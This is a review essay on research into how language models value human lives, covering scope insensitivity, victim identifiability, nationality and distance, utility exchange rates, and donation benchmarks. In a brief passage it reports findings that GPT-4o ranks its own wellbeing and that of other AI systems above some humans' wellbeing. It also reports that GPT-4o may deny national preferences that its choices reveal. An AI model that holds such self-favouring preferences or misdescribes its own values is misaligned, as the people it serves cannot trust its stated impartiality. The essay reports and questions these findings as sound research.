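These exponents can't be applied to lives, because people write about deaths differently from small winnings, and the models were rating their own supposed feelings, not the value of an outcome to someone else. But the study suggests a caution for research on victims. A model might rate a flood that kills a hundred people as just as upsetting as one that kills ten thousand, and still choose correctly when it has to decide which flood to prevent. In Takemoto's tests with self-driving cars, models generally preferred to save more people.

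### A logarithmic curve fitted to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used models' choices between outcomes to work out what the models value. In each prompt, the researchers described two states of the world and asked the model which it preferred, A or B. They asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then assumed that every outcome has a utility that varies a little each time the model considers it. For an outcome x, this utility follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

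P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts its argument into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two means are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as μ(x) pulls ahead. This is a Thurstonian model, and a computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

Some of the outcomes were quantities of a good, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve through the utilities:

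U(N) = a ln N + b

The number b is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 is zero, and a determines how quickly utility rises. The researchers used these curves to calculate how many units of one good a model treats as equal to a given quantity of another. The results include the national exchange rates that the next section examines.

Under the formula, each additional life is worth less than the one before. At N lives, one more adds about a / N. With a = 1, saving an eleventh person adds about 0.1, and saving a 1,001st adds about 0.001. Going from 100,000 lives to a million adds a × 2.3, the same as going from 1 to 10, so 900,000 additional people get the same weight as nine.

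A decision-maker who followed such a curve would make some disturbing choices. For example, it would save 100 people for certain rather than take a gamble with an even chance of saving 10 or 900, even though the gamble saves 455 people on average. This is because the average of ln 10 and ln 900 is about 4.55, slightly less than ln 100, which is about 4.61.

It would also divide money badly. Say it has $1,000, and a life costs $1 to save in one region and $10 in another. If it gives both regions the same curve and adds their utilities, it will spend $500 on each and save 550 people. Spending everything in the cheaper region would save 1,000.

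It is unclear whether any model values lives in this way. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very closely, but they removed goods from the exchange-rate comparison when the fit was too poor, so the remaining goods were selected partly for their fit. A power curve with a small exponent would also look nearly the same, so a good fit does not show that the logarithmic form is correct.

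A deeper difficulty with inferring curvature from choices between pairs is that, as Mazeika and colleagues note in their introduction to utility, a consistent set of preferences fixes only the order of the outcomes. If a model always chooses to save more people, the curves N, √N, ln N and even N² all reproduce its choices perfectly. Those choices can't show whether the model's utility for saving a thousand lives is ten times its utility for saving a hundred, or only a little higher.

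The Thurstonian model can estimate how far apart options are in utility, as well as their order, because language models' choices are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a language model chooses two lives over one 90 percent of the time, and 2,000 lives over 1,000 also 90 percent of the time. If the variances are all the same, the fitted gap in utility must be the same for both pairs, as a logarithmic curve predicts. But the percentages measure how reliably the language model tells the options apart. A person judging which of two jars holds more beans would also find 2 against 1 easier than 1,001 against 1,000, even if they thought every bean was worth the same.

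The result also depends on the assumed noise. If the utility of large numbers varies more from one answer to the next, the same percentages imply larger utility gaps between large numbers, and the curve flattens less. If a model always chooses the larger number, its choices provide very little information about the size of the gaps.

Gambles can show how a model values different numbers of lives without relying on its errors. For example, researchers could ask a model to choose between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 50 or 200. A model that values lives proportionally should take the gamble, which saves 125 on average. A model with a logarithmic value curve should be indifferent, because the average of ln 50 and ln 200 is ln 100. Changing the numbers until the model has no preference would reveal the shape of its curve.

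Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles for another purpose and found that larger models' utilities for a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. This is some reason to treat the utilities as more than a ranking. Gambles over lives would still need careful interpretation, because a model may just favor certain outcomes. Most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's study chose a sure sum over a gamble with the same expected value.

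### Preferences that do not change what a model does

Even a well-measured preference may have little effect outside the questions used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven instruction-tuned models. They first fitted utilities the same way Mazeika and colleagues did. Most outcomes were numbers of lives saved among people of different religions or nationalities, or among animals of different species, and the rest were political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back for testing.

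The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

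If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement. Adding a plea for the model to do its best improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and entries written with the plea won 77 percent of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61 percent. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no outcome attached. So the models responded to some consequences in the prompt, but not to the differences in their own rankings.

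This is good evidence that a model does not pursue its fitted utility as a goal whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about aid, because writing a better essay is not a decision about whom to help, and a well-behaved assistant should arguably put the same effort into a translation whatever the prize. When models in Mazeika and colleagues' work answered open questions by naming the option they would choose, the largest models picked the one with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

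Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that donation advice, which is closer to the decisions that matter here, gave a different result. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model that prefers one group of victims in forced choices may therefore also recommend that group to a donor. A flattening curve may not carry over in the same way. A model could rank a thousand lives only slightly above a hundred in the fitted utilities and still recommend the charity that saves a thousand, because the recommendation depends only on the order. The flattening would cause harm when the donor has to weigh numbers against something else, as in a choice between a 20 percent chance of saving a thousand people and the certainty of saving a hundred.

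## Distance and nationality in human and model judgments

A stranger on another continent is usually also a foreigner, someone we hear about secondhand and can help only through an organization. People might feel less obliged to help her for any of these reasons, even if distance itself makes no difference. Psychologists have tried to separate distance from these other factors. Raiyan's experiments and Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities deal with nationality instead, and they give opposite results.

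### Distance by itself

Nagel and Waldmann wanted to know whether distance alone reduces people's sense of obligation, so they had to exclude what usually comes with being near: more direct information, shared group membership and help that is more likely to work.

To remove these influences, an experimenter needs pairs of cases that differ only in distance. Suppose a man gets a text message from a compatriot who needs $50 for medicine, and he can send the money from his phone within a minute. The compatriot is either two streets away or at the other end of the country. Nationality, how the man learns of the need, and how well the money works are the same in both versions. If people still think he has a weaker duty in the far version, distance itself may be the cause.

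In five experiments, Nagel and Waldmann found that distance by itself did not influence people's judgments, though the experiments could have missed a small effect. So if people feel less obliged to help refugees abroad than a child in the next street, distance itself is probably not the main reason. They may be responding to nationality, to how they heard the news, or to doubts about whether their money will arrive.

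"Far away" is also ambiguous, because a person in need can be far from a potential helper but close to the helper's means of helping. *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2013) examined the location of those means, which the philosopher Frances Kamm considers morally relevant. For example, a man in Boston might own a boat in Florida, next to a drowning swimmer, and be able to launch it by remote control. Donors are often in a similar position, since a relief agency's warehouse may be a mile from the people it feeds.

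Experiments by Jay Musen, which the psychologist Joshua Greene describes in his book *Moral Tribes*, suggest the opposite. The best-known pair of cases appears in Giving What We Can's *The Economics of Morality* (2015). In one version, you are on vacation in a developing country, in a well-stocked cottage in the hills, when a typhoon leaves hundreds of people on the coast without food, water or shelter. You cannot get to the coast, but you can give money to the relief effort. Most people think you have an obligation to help. In the other version, you are at home and a friend is on vacation there. Greene reports that far fewer people see an obligation in that case.

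The typhoon cases control for the type of help, since money is the only way to help in either version. But the versions differ in ways other than distance. The vacationer is a guest in the country and has just been through the same storm as the victims. In the version set at home, the friend is closer to the disaster and could give instead, so you are no longer the obvious person to help. Either difference could weaken the sense of duty even if distance has no effect.

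Nagel and Waldmann's result deserves more weight on whether physical distance itself matters, because they designed their experiments to exclude other differences between near and distant cases. Musen's result may be a better guide to how people respond to actual disasters, where distance usually comes with such differences.

### Children, relatives and compatriots

*Does Distance Matter* (2024) compared how 406 American adults and children aged five to nine judged whether pairs of strangers were obliged to help one another. The strangers were physically or socially close or far apart. Children of about six were more likely than eight-year-olds and adults to say the strangers were obliged to help, and they gave physical distance less weight.

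The adults in this study took physical distance into account, which is hard to reconcile with Nagel and Waldmann's result. The participants may have assumed that someone nearby could help more easily, or that people who live near each other belong to the same community. Experimenters can rule out such assumptions only by telling participants that help would work equally well from anywhere.

On social distance, only the adults thought that similarity between two strangers strengthened the duty to help, but participants of all ages generally thought that explicitly belonging to the same group did. Group membership therefore seems to affect children's judgments at a younger age than distance does.

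A larger study, *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall and Gollwitzer, 2022), found a similar change with age in judgments about relationships among 1,140 children and adults in five societies. Most adults think only relatives and others close to a person have to help them. Younger children generally thought parents, friends and strangers all had to help a person in need. Marshall and Gollwitzer take this as evidence that such distinctions are not a natural default in human reasoning.

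If children come to excuse distant strangers from helping only as they grow up, they may learn this partly from what adults say, and a language model could learn it from what adults write. But children are also learning practical facts as they grow up, such as that a stranger in another city can't arrive in time. They may be applying those facts rather than a rule about distance. A model could learn the same facts and still treat a distant victim's claim as equal whenever help would work just as well.

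People also favor their own group when donations are hypothetical. For example, participants in Majumder and colleagues' replication offered less for Russian children. In later work that Raiyan cites, Kogut and Ritov found the singularity effect only for victims from the participant's own group. That result inspired Raiyan's only experiment on where victims live.

### Emily, Katya and Rokia

Raiyan's Experiment 10 tested whether models trained mainly on English-language, Western text favor identified victims more strongly when the victims are culturally close, or whether later training has removed such differences. It again gave the 16 models an imaginary $5 to donate, along with a description of either one child in the Appalachian region of the United States, Moldova or Mali, or sick and poor children in general in one of those places.

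Across 5,989 answers, the identified American child received $4.08 on average and the identified Malian child $3.80, a gap of 28 cents (d = 0.30). Statistical victims received an average of $2.88 in Appalachia, $2.86 in Moldova and $2.80 in Mali. Identification added about $1.20 to gifts for American victims and $1.00 to gifts for Malian ones. The effect of identification had a partial eta squared of .241, about 40 times that of location (.006).

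One model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounts for a good part of the gap. It gave $4.53 in the near condition and $2.76 in the far one, and Raiyan writes that it largely drives the effect. If these are averages for identified children, and if every model gave the same number of answers, its $1.77 gap contributes about 11 cents to the overall 28. Without this model, the other 15 would still give the American child about 18 cents more.

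The significance test again counts every answer as separate, so it overstates the certainty. Raiyan also describes the profiles as carefully matched, but the printed texts differ in ways that matter:

| | Appalachia | Moldova | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified child, aged 7 | Emily | Katya | Rokia |
| Weight | 35 pounds | 30 pounds | 28 pounds |
| Condition | Severe illness | Severe illness | Severe malnutrition and a treatable illness |
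| Text states that the family cannot afford treatment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seriously ill children in the statistical version | 50,000 | More than 30,000 | More than 500,000, including neighboring countries |

Rokia's lower weight and malnutrition suggest greater need, which should have raised gifts to her. She also shares her name, age and country with the girl in *Sympathy and callousness*, though their stories differ, and a model that associated the two girls might have given her more. The 28 cents may therefore understate how much the models favored the American child. But only Emily's and Katya's texts mention a family that cannot pay, which may have raised gifts to them. The results do not separate these influences from the effect of nationality.

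The statistical versions have a simpler problem, which is that Mali's figure for seriously ill children is ten times Appalachia's. In Experiment 7, the drop from one victim to three million averaged about 14 cents for each tenfold increase. That is enough to explain the whole 8-cent difference between Appalachia and Mali, so the models may not have favored American statistical victims at all.

It is also unclear whom Emily is near. The models had to answer as a study participant who had earned $5, but the prompt didn't include where the participant lived. Raiyan treats American victims as near because the implied audience is American. This is a reasonable guess about a survey in English that pays in dollars, but a model has no location. An American participant in Seattle would be more than 2,000 miles from Appalachia, and a participant in Chișinău would be much closer to Katya than to Emily.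 The experiment therefore varies nationality, culture and the wealth of the victim's country together, and we can learn little from it about physical distance.

Raiyan concludes that the results partly support the idea that tuning evens out differences between groups. Part of the evidence is that tuned Llama 3 models gave $5 wherever the victim lived. But $5 was the most they could give, so they would have looked impartial even if they strongly favored Emily. GPT-OSS-20B was also tuned, yet it showed the largest gap that Raiyan singles out. A better test would raise or remove the $5 limit and include results for the base models.

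### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues compared nationalities more directly, by calculating how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to a life in another. They used the logarithmic curves that they had fitted to models' choices. For lives in countries X and Y, the utilities are

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

U_Y(N) = a_Y ln N + b_Y

To find the number of lives in Y that matches N_X lives in X, we set the two utilities equal and solve for N_Y:

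N_Y = exp[(a_X ln N_X + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y]

If both curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to a fixed exchange rate:

N_Y / N_X = exp[(b_X − b_Y) / a]

If both slopes are 1, b_X is 2.3 and b_Y is 0, one life in X has a utility of 2.3. Ten lives in Y have a utility of ln 10, which is also about 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten to one.

When the slopes differ, a published rate depends on the quantities that the researchers compare. Suppose a_X = 1 and b_X = 2, while a_Y = 1.25 and b_Y = 1. One life in X then equals about 2.2 lives in Y, which suggests that the model favors X, but 1,000 lives in X equal only about 559 in Y, which suggests that it favors Y. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions so that the rate from X to Y is always the reciprocal of the rate from Y to X. This makes the rates easier to report, but a single number still doesn't show how the rate changes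 with quantity.

The fitted utilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States. The model traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If it had simply absorbed the attention English-language writers pay to people near them, it should have put Americans at or near the top. The results also don't look like a simple preference for the poor, since Japan is a rich country.

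### How a small preference can produce a large rate

The ten-to-one figure may be so high partly because of scope insensitivity. The formula divides the gap between the countries by the slope, so the same gap produces a larger rate when the curve is flatter. In every row of the table below, the utility of one life is 0.5 higher in country X than in country Y. The two variances in the choice model add up to 1, so the model chooses one life in X over one in Y 69 percent of the time.

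| Slope a | Lives in Y equal to one in X | How often the model chooses ten lives over one in the same country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 99 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 88 percent |
| 0.2 | 12 | 68 percent |

All three models show the same preference when the numbers are equal. The model in the last row has the most extreme exchange rate, mainly because it hardly distinguishes ten lives from one. A developer correcting that rate would need to address the model's response to numbers at least as much as its response to nationality. For GPT-4o, the slope would show which of these responses better explains the exchange rate, so anyone quoting the rate should also quote the slope.

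The wording of the question is another reason for caution. The prompt presents both options as observations about the state of the world, and the model must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which *implied* state it prefers. A report that a hundred people in Pakistan have been saved may imply an effective relief program or a recent disaster, so the model's choice could reflect these inferences as well as the value it gives to the lives.

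A model also has no way to answer that the options are equally good. If it picks at random or always picks the option listed first, each option is chosen 50 percent of the time when averaged over both orders, which correctly suggests indifference. But a model that counts all lives equally might still break ties consistently, for example by choosing the poorer country. It would then choose that country every time the numbers matched, which would appear in the fitted curves as a large difference in value.

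Comparisons of unequal numbers can show whether a model uses country only as a tie-breaker, because such a model should switch as soon as the other country has one more life at stake. The test works only if the numbers are close together. If researchers offer ten lives in one country against ten and then a hundred in the other, a switch between the two questions shows only that the model values one life in the first country at somewhere between one and ten lives in the second. Allowing the model to answer "equally good" would be more informative than adding many more forced choices.

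### Why the two model studies disagree

The models in Raiyan's study gave slightly more to an American child, while GPT-4o's choices ranked American lives below Chinese and Pakistani ones. GPT-4o was not among Raiyan's 16 models, so this contrast may reflect differences between models. The results for GPT-OSS-20B alone show how much the pattern can vary.

The tasks also differ. In Raiyan's experiment, each conversation mentioned victims from only one place, so nothing in the text drew attention to favoritism. Mazeika and colleagues put two countries side by side, and a model trained to avoid favoring rich or Western countries might overcorrect when it sees both. The models in Experiment 10 were also answering "as a person would", so their small preference for Emily could be a prediction that American participants favor American children. Majumder and colleagues' results suggest that they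 do.

Another difference is that Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives, while Raiyan found a gap almost entirely between identified children. Both findings could hold for the same model, which might give Emily more than Rokia when it reads their stories separately but still choose to save a hundred Malians over a hundred Americans.

Neither study establishes where its pattern came from. GPT-4o's ranking fits neither of Raiyan's hypotheses, because simple inheritance from Western text predicts a preference for Americans and successful equalization predicts no preference. The ranking could still be inherited in another way, since training text includes many arguments that rich countries neglect lives in poor ones, and raters may reward answers that show concern for people abroad. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more similar utilities in general, and suspect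 that overlapping training text is the reason. To test whether training text also explains the nationality pattern, they would have to calculate the exchange rates for a base model and its tuned version.

### Professed impartiality

When asked directly, models tend to endorse equal concern for everyone. Researchers often measure this with the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a questionnaire that the philosopher Guy Kahane, the psychologist Jim Everett and their colleagues published in 2018. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure *impartial beneficence*, including one that says we should care equally about all human beings and not favor those who are physically or emotionally close to us. The other four measure *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Researchers score the two parts separately because someone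 can accept one and reject the other, for example by giving most of her income to strangers but refusing to torture anyone to prevent an attack.

Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi agreed with all the statements on impartial beneficence. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024), Marraffini and colleagues tested 15 newer models on utilitarian dilemmas based on the scale. Most of the models favored impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, a combination that differed from ordinary people's views.

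Agreement always counts as the utilitarian answer on this scale, so a model that tends to agree with anything would score high on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Most of Marraffini and colleagues' models did not score high on instrumental harm, so a general habit of agreeing cannot explain their results. But a model could still have learned that equal concern for all is the respectable answer, without applying it in particular cases.

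Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, although its choices rank them. A model can represent the principle that all lives count equally and still have to answer "A" or "B" when the choice is between equal numbers of Americans and Pakistanis. The two answers conflict only if the model would give up more lives in one country to save fewer in another. A ten-to-one exchange rate implies that it would, but that inference is especially sensitive to the fitted slope and the spacing of the numbers.

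People who fall short of impartial beneficence usually favor their own family, group or country. GPT-4o's national ranking does not fit this pattern, since it places Americans below the Chinese and Pakistanis even though an American company built the model. So a model that scores high on the scale but makes unequal choices does not necessarily share human partiality.

To connect principles with judgments about cases, researchers need to measure both in the same respondents. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) did this with people in two experiments on the duty to help close relatives, distant relatives and strangers. They examined whether the strength of the duty depends on kinship, whether it affects how people evaluate a helper, and whether a person's moral values influence both. A similar study could give several models the Oxford scale and a set of choices, then check whether models that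 score higher on impartial beneficence treat near and far victims more equally.

### Relationships when the helper is a model

Mazeika and colleagues compared how GPT-4o values its own wellbeing and people's, measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). According to their fitted utilities, GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people. The Oxford scale would not detect these preferences because its statement about equal concern covers only human beings.

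The objections to the national exchange rates also apply to reading this as the model's version of favoring one's family. It is also unclear what a quality-adjusted life year would be for a chatbot. A model might take the meaning from science fiction or from discussions of AI rights, in which case its choices would be little evidence of how it would treat a user's relatives.

The relationships that matter in practice are the user's. Suppose a woman has $2,000 and asks a model whether to spend it on her brother's dental surgery or on treatment that would save a stranger's sight. If the model advises her to pay for the surgery, its advice may reflect her duty to her brother rather than a judgment that his welfare matters more than the stranger's. The same model could be strictly impartial when it divides a hospital's budget between two patients who are unrelated to anyone making the decision.

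A fair test would vary only the user's relationship to the person who needs help. That person could be the user's brother, cousin, neighbor or a stranger, with the same illness, cost and chance of recovery. Researchers could then repeat the question for an official who must choose among the same people but has no tie to them. If the brother's advantage disappears, the model is responding to the relationship and not to some other detail in his description.

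### Separating miles from borders

A test of physical distance in models has to specify where the giver is, which neither Raiyan nor Mazeika and colleagues did. It also has to break the usual link between distance and nationality. Border cities make this possible. Suppose the user lives in El Paso, Texas, and a child called Sofia needs medicine:

| | Near the user | Far from the user |
|---|---|---|
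| Same country | El Paso | Bangor, Maine |
| Another country | Ciudad Juárez, just across the Mexican border | Córdoba, Argentina |

Bangor is about 2,000 miles from El Paso, while Ciudad Juárez is just across the border. Sofia should receive more in El Paso and Ciudad Juárez than in the other two cities if a model responds to distance, and more in El Paso and Bangor if it responds to nationality. Her name is plausible in all four cities, so it can stay the same.

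The prompts would also have to state that the medicine costs the same everywhere, that a transfer arrives at once and that no one else is about to pay. Otherwise a model could sensibly favor El Paso because the money might work better there. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a study of people that varies spatial distance, social distance and the cost to the helper. Varying the cost would be useful for models too, because a model might call a $5 gift obligatory in all four cities and judge the cities differently only when the medicine costs $500.

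Researchers could then change the user's location to Córdoba and leave everything else the same. A model that responds to distance from the user should now favor the Sofia in Córdoba. If it still gives most to the girl in El Paso, it is favoring Americans or assuming that the user is American.

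## What reasoning, comparison and warnings do to the effects

Suppose a donor gives $3 to an appeal about one hungry girl and, a week later, $1 to an appeal about a famine. If she would change these gifts after seeing the two appeals together, the difference looks like an oversight by her own standards. If she would still give the girl three times as much after thinking it over, anyone who calls this a mistake has to argue that her standards are wrong. Researchers therefore test whether a pattern persists when people compare the appeals, reason about them or are warned about the effect.

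Such tests can mislead, since people sometimes reason badly or change an answer because the question hints that they should. A change is better evidence of an error in the first answer when nobody has suggested what the right answer is.

### Seeing both appeals at once

In *separate evaluation* people judge one case alone, and in *joint evaluation* they judge two or more side by side. Kogut and Ritov's students gave more to one identified child than to eight when they saw only one appeal, but this preference disappeared when they saw both.

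Raiyan explains such changes with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. A donor who reads that a clinic treats 300 patients a month may not know whether that is a lot. She has a better idea after reading about a clinic that treats 40. A photograph of one patient can move her without any comparison. The number eight may have meant little to the students until they saw an appeal for one child next to it.

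If this is right, the preference for the single child was at least partly an oversight. But showing the cases side by side also makes it obvious what the researchers are comparing, so some students may have changed their answers to look fair.

Raiyan's Experiment 4 compared an identified child with statistical famine victims instead of one child with eight. Models that read only one appeal gave $2.94 to the child or $2.78 to the famine victims (d = 0.14). Models that read both gave $2.85. The difference between $2.94 and $2.85 corresponds to a d of 0.07, and Raiyan concludes that comparison halves the effect. But this difference is between models that read about the child alone and models that read both appeals. Measuring the preference under joint evaluation would require separate amounts for the child and the famine victims from models that had read both.

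Another part of the experiment provides those amounts. The models divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the wider food crisis, and could also keep some. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. (This adds up to $5.06, which is more than rounding can explain, so some answers probably broke the rule that the amounts must total $5.)

Rokia received nearly twice as much as the fund when the models saw both together, while identified children received 6 percent more when the models read the appeals separately. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because a shared budget forces a choice that separate gifts do not. But the preference clearly persisted when the models could see both options.

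The wording may have favored Rokia, because the prompt mentioned her first and did not state what a dollar would achieve in either place. The students had an easier comparison, because eight children are plainly more than one, whereas the size of the famine did not in itself give the models a reason to prefer the fund.

### Reasoning before an answer

*Chain-of-thought prompting* means instructing a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which often improves results in arithmetic and logic. Raiyan expected it to reduce gifts to identified children, because deliberation seems to dampen people's emotional reactions.

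In Experiment 6, the models received one of three reasoning instructions or none. The standard instruction was to think step by step about the situation, the impact of their donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. The empathetic instruction was to consider the victims' feelings and daily lives. The utilitarian instruction was to consider lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

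| Instruction | Identified | Statistical | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction nearly tripled the effect, and only the utilitarian one removed it. Individual models varied widely. With the standard instruction, GPT-OSS-20B favored statistical victims (d = −1.10), while Granite 3.3 8B showed no preference. The tuned version of Llama 3 70B had a d of 6.37, but only because its gifts to identified children hardly varied from $5.

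Raiyan suggests that sympathy accumulates as a model writes, with each sentence building on the first emotional response to the child. The paper does not check this against the models' written reasoning. If accumulating sympathy were the cause, the empathetic instruction should have produced the widest gap, but it raised gifts to both kinds of victim and left a narrower gap than the standard instruction.

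The order of the answer is also a problem, as it was for the distress ratings. The required format put the donation first and the reasoning last, so reasoning could affect the amount only if a model did it before starting its answer.

A more mundane explanation is that the standard instruction was about the impact of the donation, and only the letter about the child contains a promise of impact. A model following that instruction would then have had a reason to give the child more, even if names and ages had no effect on its decision.

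The utilitarian instruction closed the gap mainly by raising gifts to statistical victims by 40 cents. In the human experiments, however, teaching and arithmetic were associated with smaller gifts to Rokia. The instruction might therefore help a charity that wants a model to weigh cases evenly, and Raiyan recommends adding something like it to the standing instructions of models that allocate aid.

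But the instruction gave the models a standard, lives saved per dollar, and they applied it. This does not show that they had recognized and corrected a mistake. An instruction to honor the claims of people we know about might have strengthened the preference for the child just as reliably.

*Street-Level AI* tested reflection that came before the decision. In an earlier experiment, making predictions about homeless households led about a third of the human participants to change whom they favored for intensive housing support, shifting from the households at greatest risk toward those more likely to stay out of homelessness. When models made their own predictions first, their choices stayed much the same.

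Even when a model reasons first, the standard it uses may depend on the question. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast models as one of four pirates sharing a treasure and compared their judgments with those of 150 people. They also used another model to label the main criterion behind each decision in the written reasoning of three models.

When these three models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they usually checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they saw all the shares and could swap, they mostly reasoned about what they would gain, unless no other share was worth more to them than their own.

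The pirates were judging their own shares, so these results do not measure generosity. But the wording of a question about aid could have a similar effect. "How much would you give this child?" may steer a model's reasoning toward generosity, and "Which program should we fund?" toward outcomes.

### A lesson and two warm-up exercises

In Experiment 2, half of the prompts included a lesson about the identifiable victim effect. Gifts to identified children stayed the same, while gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54. People who read a similar lesson gave less to Rokia, an identified child, which nearly closed the gap. The results are therefore opposite in the most important respect, although Raiyan writes that the experiment closely replicates the human result.

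The lesson was only that people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. It contained no claim that this is a mistake and no instruction to change it. The models were also answering as study participants, so they could have treated the lesson as a description of how a participant behaves. A wider gap would then be a sensible response to the prompt.

Raiyan reports that 94.5 percent of the models' answers showed knowledge of the effect, and calls the failure to act on it a "bias blind spot". But Raiyan named the effect when asking the models whether they were aware of it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model had recognized the effect in its own gifts. A model can also show knowledge of the effect without treating it as an error. GPT-OSS-20B was the one exception to the general pattern. After the lesson, it gave less to identified children (d = −0.59)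 but not to statistical victims.

In Experiment 5, each prompt began with either arithmetic problems or questions asking for one-word feelings about things such as home or a newborn kitten. Identified children received $3.35 after the questions about feelings and $2.84 after the arithmetic (d = 0.51). Gifts to statistical victims hardly differed (d = 0.09). The published averages imply that the gap between identified and statistical victims was about 49 cents after the questions about feelings and 8 cents after the arithmetic.

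Like the human version, the experiment had no group without an exercise, so it cannot show by itself which exercise caused the difference. In Experiments 4 and 6, identified children received $2.94 and $3.00 without any exercise. Compared with that rough baseline, the questions about feelings raised gifts more than the arithmetic lowered them. The required answer format also had no space for the exercises, so some models may have read the questions without answering them.

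Raiyan summarizes these methods for reducing the effect in a table that partly conflicts with the detailed results:

| Method | Change in d according to the summary | What the detailed results show |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian instruction | 0.15 to −0.05 | The same change |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.14 to 0.07 | 0.07 does not measure the preference under joint evaluation |
| Arithmetic exercise | 0.51 to 0.08 | 0.51 is the difference between the two exercises for identified children, not a baseline |
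| Lesson about the effect | 0.35 to 0.19 | The gap widened, and 0.19 is the size of the fall in gifts to statistical victims |
| Empathetic instruction | 0.15 to 0.28 | The same change |

Raiyan lists the utilitarian instruction, comparison and arithmetic as reliable ways to reduce the effect. Only the utilitarian instruction has clear support in the detailed results, and the doubts about repeated answers apply to it too. If the usual gap without any exercise is about d = 0.15, as in Experiments 4 and 6, then arithmetic reduced it by roughly half, not by the 84 percent Raiyan reports.

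### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The form of the answer can also change which applicants a model favors. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using 1.3 million campaigns from the fundraising website GoFundMe as a guide, and gave each applicant a name that suggested a race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

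The models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones, but ranked Asian applicants slightly below white ones. These differences were less than a tenth of a rating point or of a place in the ranking, but a researcher who had used only one of the tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Models divided the money more equally when the comparison was obvious. In some prompts, the requests were identical except for the names, and most models almost always gave everyone the same amount. In others, the applicants' circumstances also varied, which disguised the test. The median model then split the money equally in only 2 percent of the prompts about race, and the average gap between white applicants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

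Part of that rise may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favors, and random variation alone pushes such an average above zero. Lukk considers several explanations for the equal splits. The models may have detected a test of bias, or the prompts may have resembled bias tests in their training data. Equal shares may also be the right answer when applicants differ only in name.

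The models gave applicants different amounts depending on why they needed help. Applicants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received an average of $469 more than those whose own choices had led to it. Applicants who gave a stigmatized cause, such as heavy drinking, received $795 more if they had also taken a step such as starting treatment. The models rarely split the money equally in these comparisons, even when the requests were otherwise identical. Lukk found the same pattern across models and tasks. It matches how people tend to judge who deserves help, though Lukk does not claim that models should copy those judgments.

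All the applicants in *FairFund-Bench* were identified individuals, so it does not measure the identifiable victim effect, but it helps to interpret the shared budget in Experiment 4. If models treated identification as they treat race, they should have divided the money equally when they saw Rokia next to the general fund. They favored Rokia instead, which suggests that they treat identification as a reason to give, much as they treat need that is not the person's fault.

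The parallel is loose because Rokia and the fund differed in more than identification, and the two studies tested mostly different models. A closer test would list a named applicant and an anonymous one together, with the same illness and costs. Researchers could run it once with everything else identical and once among applicants whose circumstances varied.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

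A model may change its answer after an instruction to reason simply because the prompt is different. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, irrelevant passages to moral questions, describing things such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell.

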